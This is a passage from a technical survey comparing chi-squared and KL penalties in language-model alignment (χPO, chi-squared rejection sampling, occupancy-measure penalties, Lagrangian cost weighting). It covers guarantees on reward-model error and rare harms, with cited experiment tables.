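For the worst policy in the half-nat KL ball, whose chi-squared divergence is about 2,570, this bound gives 5.1%, which is the policy's actual harm rate. The earlier bound by Cho and colleagues is much looser because it leaves out $p$. The divergence is hard to measure, however. It equals the average density ratio of the new policy's outputs minus one, and for this policy nearly all of that average comes from the harmful 5% of outputs, which a small sample can easily miss.

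### Learning from a flawed reward model

Theorists began studying chi-squared penalties for language models because of errors in the reward model, not because of rare harms. Let $e^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on base outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average absolute error on a new policy's outputs is at most

$$\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,e^2}.$$

The chi-squared divergence therefore measures how much optimization can magnify an error that looks small on base samples.

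Huang, Zhan and colleagues use a chi-squared penalty in χPO, a variant of DPO. DPO's loss compares $\beta \log w$ for the chosen and rejected outputs, and χPO replaces $\log w$ with $w + \log w$. The $w$ term comes from the chi-squared penalty and discourages large ratios. The logarithm keeps every probability above zero, so the policy still determines the reward differences between outputs.

Their main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy $\pi'$. If $C = 1 + \chi^2(\pi' \parallel \pi_0)$, the shortfall in true reward is at most of order

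$$\sqrt{C\,e^2} + \beta\,C + \frac{e^2}{\beta}.$$

A good choice of $\beta$ makes all three terms about $\sqrt{C e^2}$. With $n$ comparisons, $e^2$ is roughly proportional to $1/n$, but the constant grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. The guarantee is useful when some good policy stays reasonably close to the base. Ordinary DPO has no such guarantee, because its errors can depend on outputs that both the base and the good policy rarely produce.

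Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a base policy that gives a decent output half the time and two rare outputs, one excellent and one bad, with probability $1/(2n)$ each. A dataset of $n$ comparisons may well contain neither rare output, and the fitted reward model can then confuse them. With 1,000 comparisons and a temperature of 0.072, the exact KL tilt under the mistaken reward model returns the bad output half the time, compared with about 0.4% of the time under the combined penalty.

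The researchers trained Pythia-1b, a small language model, to summarize Reddit posts. They used GPT-4o to judge how often the summaries beat a baseline, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
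| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings, the methods have almost the same win rate, with a difference within the standard errors. χPO is much less sensitive to a weak penalty or too much training. Part of that advantage comes from comparing the methods at equal $\beta$, where χPO's penalty is stronger and its policies stayed much closer to the base in KL.

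The theorem also assumes a limit on the reward differences implied by the policy over all pairs of outputs, including pairs that never appear in the data. Without that assumption, χPO can fail as DPO did in the clinical-note example, by moving probability to outputs outside the data. The algorithm's loss clips these differences, but only on training pairs. A harm bound of $1 + a$ would also need evidence about the trained network's density ratios on other outputs.

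### Selection with a chi-squared penalty

Rejection sampling can produce the chi-squared policy without training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that estimates the constant $\nu$ from one batch of base outputs. It then draws a second batch and accepts each output with probability proportional to $\max(0, r-\nu)$. If it accepts none, it returns one extra base output.

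The exact version needs at most $1 + a$ draws on average, compared with up to $e^a$ for the KL tilt. At $a = 10$, that is at most 11 draws instead of up to about 22,000. The returned output is always one of $N + 1$ base draws, so the density ratio is also at most $N + 1$, even if the estimate of $\nu$ is poor.

Huang, Block and colleagues prove that the chi-squared method attains the best possible worst-case dependence on the reward model's error, and that drawing more samples cannot push its performance below a guaranteed level. Under best-of-$N$, the possible loss from reward errors grows with $\sqrt{N}$. In an experiment on grade-school mathematics, best-of-$N$ accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ increased, while the chi-squared method's accuracy did not fall. The developer still has to choose $\beta$, and the best choice depends on the reward model's error, which is usually unknown.

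A KL penalty can also give good guarantees if the learner lowers each estimated reward more when less data supports it. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, and then take the exact tilt. The data needed to reach a given optimality gap then depends on how well the base policy covers the optimal policy, rather than every policy. For a family of penalties that includes chi-squared, they need neither the lowered estimates nor any assumption about coverage.

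*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports that results for a KL penalty without lowered reward estimates require either coverage of all policies or an amount of data that can grow exponentially with $1/\beta$. These theorems measure the gap in the penalized score, so they do not show that a KL penalty matches a chi-squared penalty on true reward. They also do not change the harm bound for a KL tilt, because a harmful output can still rank highest under lowered estimates.

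### Penalizing where an agent ends up

In long tasks, small changes in each action can lead to very different situations. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the example of an insulin-dosing agent whose objective puts too much weight on the cost of the drug. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the distribution of actions, but eventually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalize the chi-squared divergence between *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there.

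Their theorem assumes that the objective and the true reward have a correlation $\rho > 0$ under the base. Let $G$ be the gain in the objective and $G_{\text{true}}$ the gain in true reward, each divided by its standard deviation under the base. Then

$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy has improved on the base policy. They also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions alone can give such a guarantee in general.

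The table shows the median true reward over five seeds, with the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
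| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Penalizing occupancy divergence instead of action divergence made a large difference for insulin dosing, where neither action penalty improved on the base policy. Replacing KL with chi-squared usually made a smaller difference. For RLHF with single replies, action and occupancy divergence are equivalent, and chi-squared's lead over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The occupancy penalties in the table count both states and actions. In traffic control, a chi-squared penalty on states alone barely improved on the base policy.

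Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the occupancy ratio with a neural network, so their trained agents have no exact guarantee. They also selected the best coefficients using the true reward, which a developer would not normally have.

The correlation is a poor guide to rare harms. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true reward equals the score except when a one-in-a-million harm, unrelated to the score, subtracts 100 points. The true correlation is 0.945, but a sample of 10,000 outputs would almost certainly contain no harm and show a correlation of 1. A developer who used that estimate and made the penalty coefficient proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, as the theorem suggests, would set it to zero.

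### Adding a measured harm to the objective

A developer who can detect a harm can penalize it by optimizing $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ measures the harm and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty. This lowers the measured harm but widens the objective's range, which weakens the range-based bound for every other harm.

In the running example, let $c$ be 1 for a measured harm and 0 otherwise. The range grows from 1 to $1 + \lambda$, so $a$ grows from 2 to $2(1+\lambda)$. The next table gives upper limits per million for a measured and an unmeasured harm, each with a base rate of one in a million.

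| Weight $\lambda$ | Measured harm | Unmeasured harm, from the range alone | Unmeasured harm, if at most 1% of base outputs incur the measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 25 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 403 | 7.5 |

The last column uses the normalizer $Z$. At least 99% of base outputs incur no penalty and score at least 0, so $Z$ is at least 0.99 and the cap is at most $e^2/0.99$. Penalizing a rare harm therefore weakens the other guarantees only slightly, provided the developer has measured how rare the harm is.

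Learned cost models are more of a problem because they score every output and may give negative costs to replies that seem especially harmless. If $c$ ranges from $-1$ to 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.6, then $a$ is 4.4 and the odds bound for an unmeasured harm rises to 81 in a million. Replacing negative costs with zero prevents the cost model from raising the maximum score.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, choose $\lambda$ automatically. They draw base outputs for a small set of prompts and search for the $\lambda$ at which the tilt's average cost just meets a chosen limit. A binary search works because raising $\lambda$ never increases this average cost. Their error bound for the estimated $\lambda$ has a term containing the exponential of twice the widened range-to-temperature ratio. If that ratio is 3.2, bringing the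 term below a tenth of the maximum cost would take about ten million outputs per prompt.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the method with best-of-$N$ on two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. For Llama the calibrated weight was 0.6. According to their reward and cost models, smaller weights broke the limit on average cost and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed between weights of 0, 0.6 and 2. They attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. The weight may also have changed the cost models' scores without making the replies much safer.

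Best-of-$N$ keeps its cap of $N$ at any weight, so the wider range does not weaken its guarantee for unmeasured harms. The paper also notes that calibrating to an average cost can hide rare but severe failures. If a one-in-a-million harm has a cost of 1, even a thousandfold increase in its probability adds only about 0.001 to the average.
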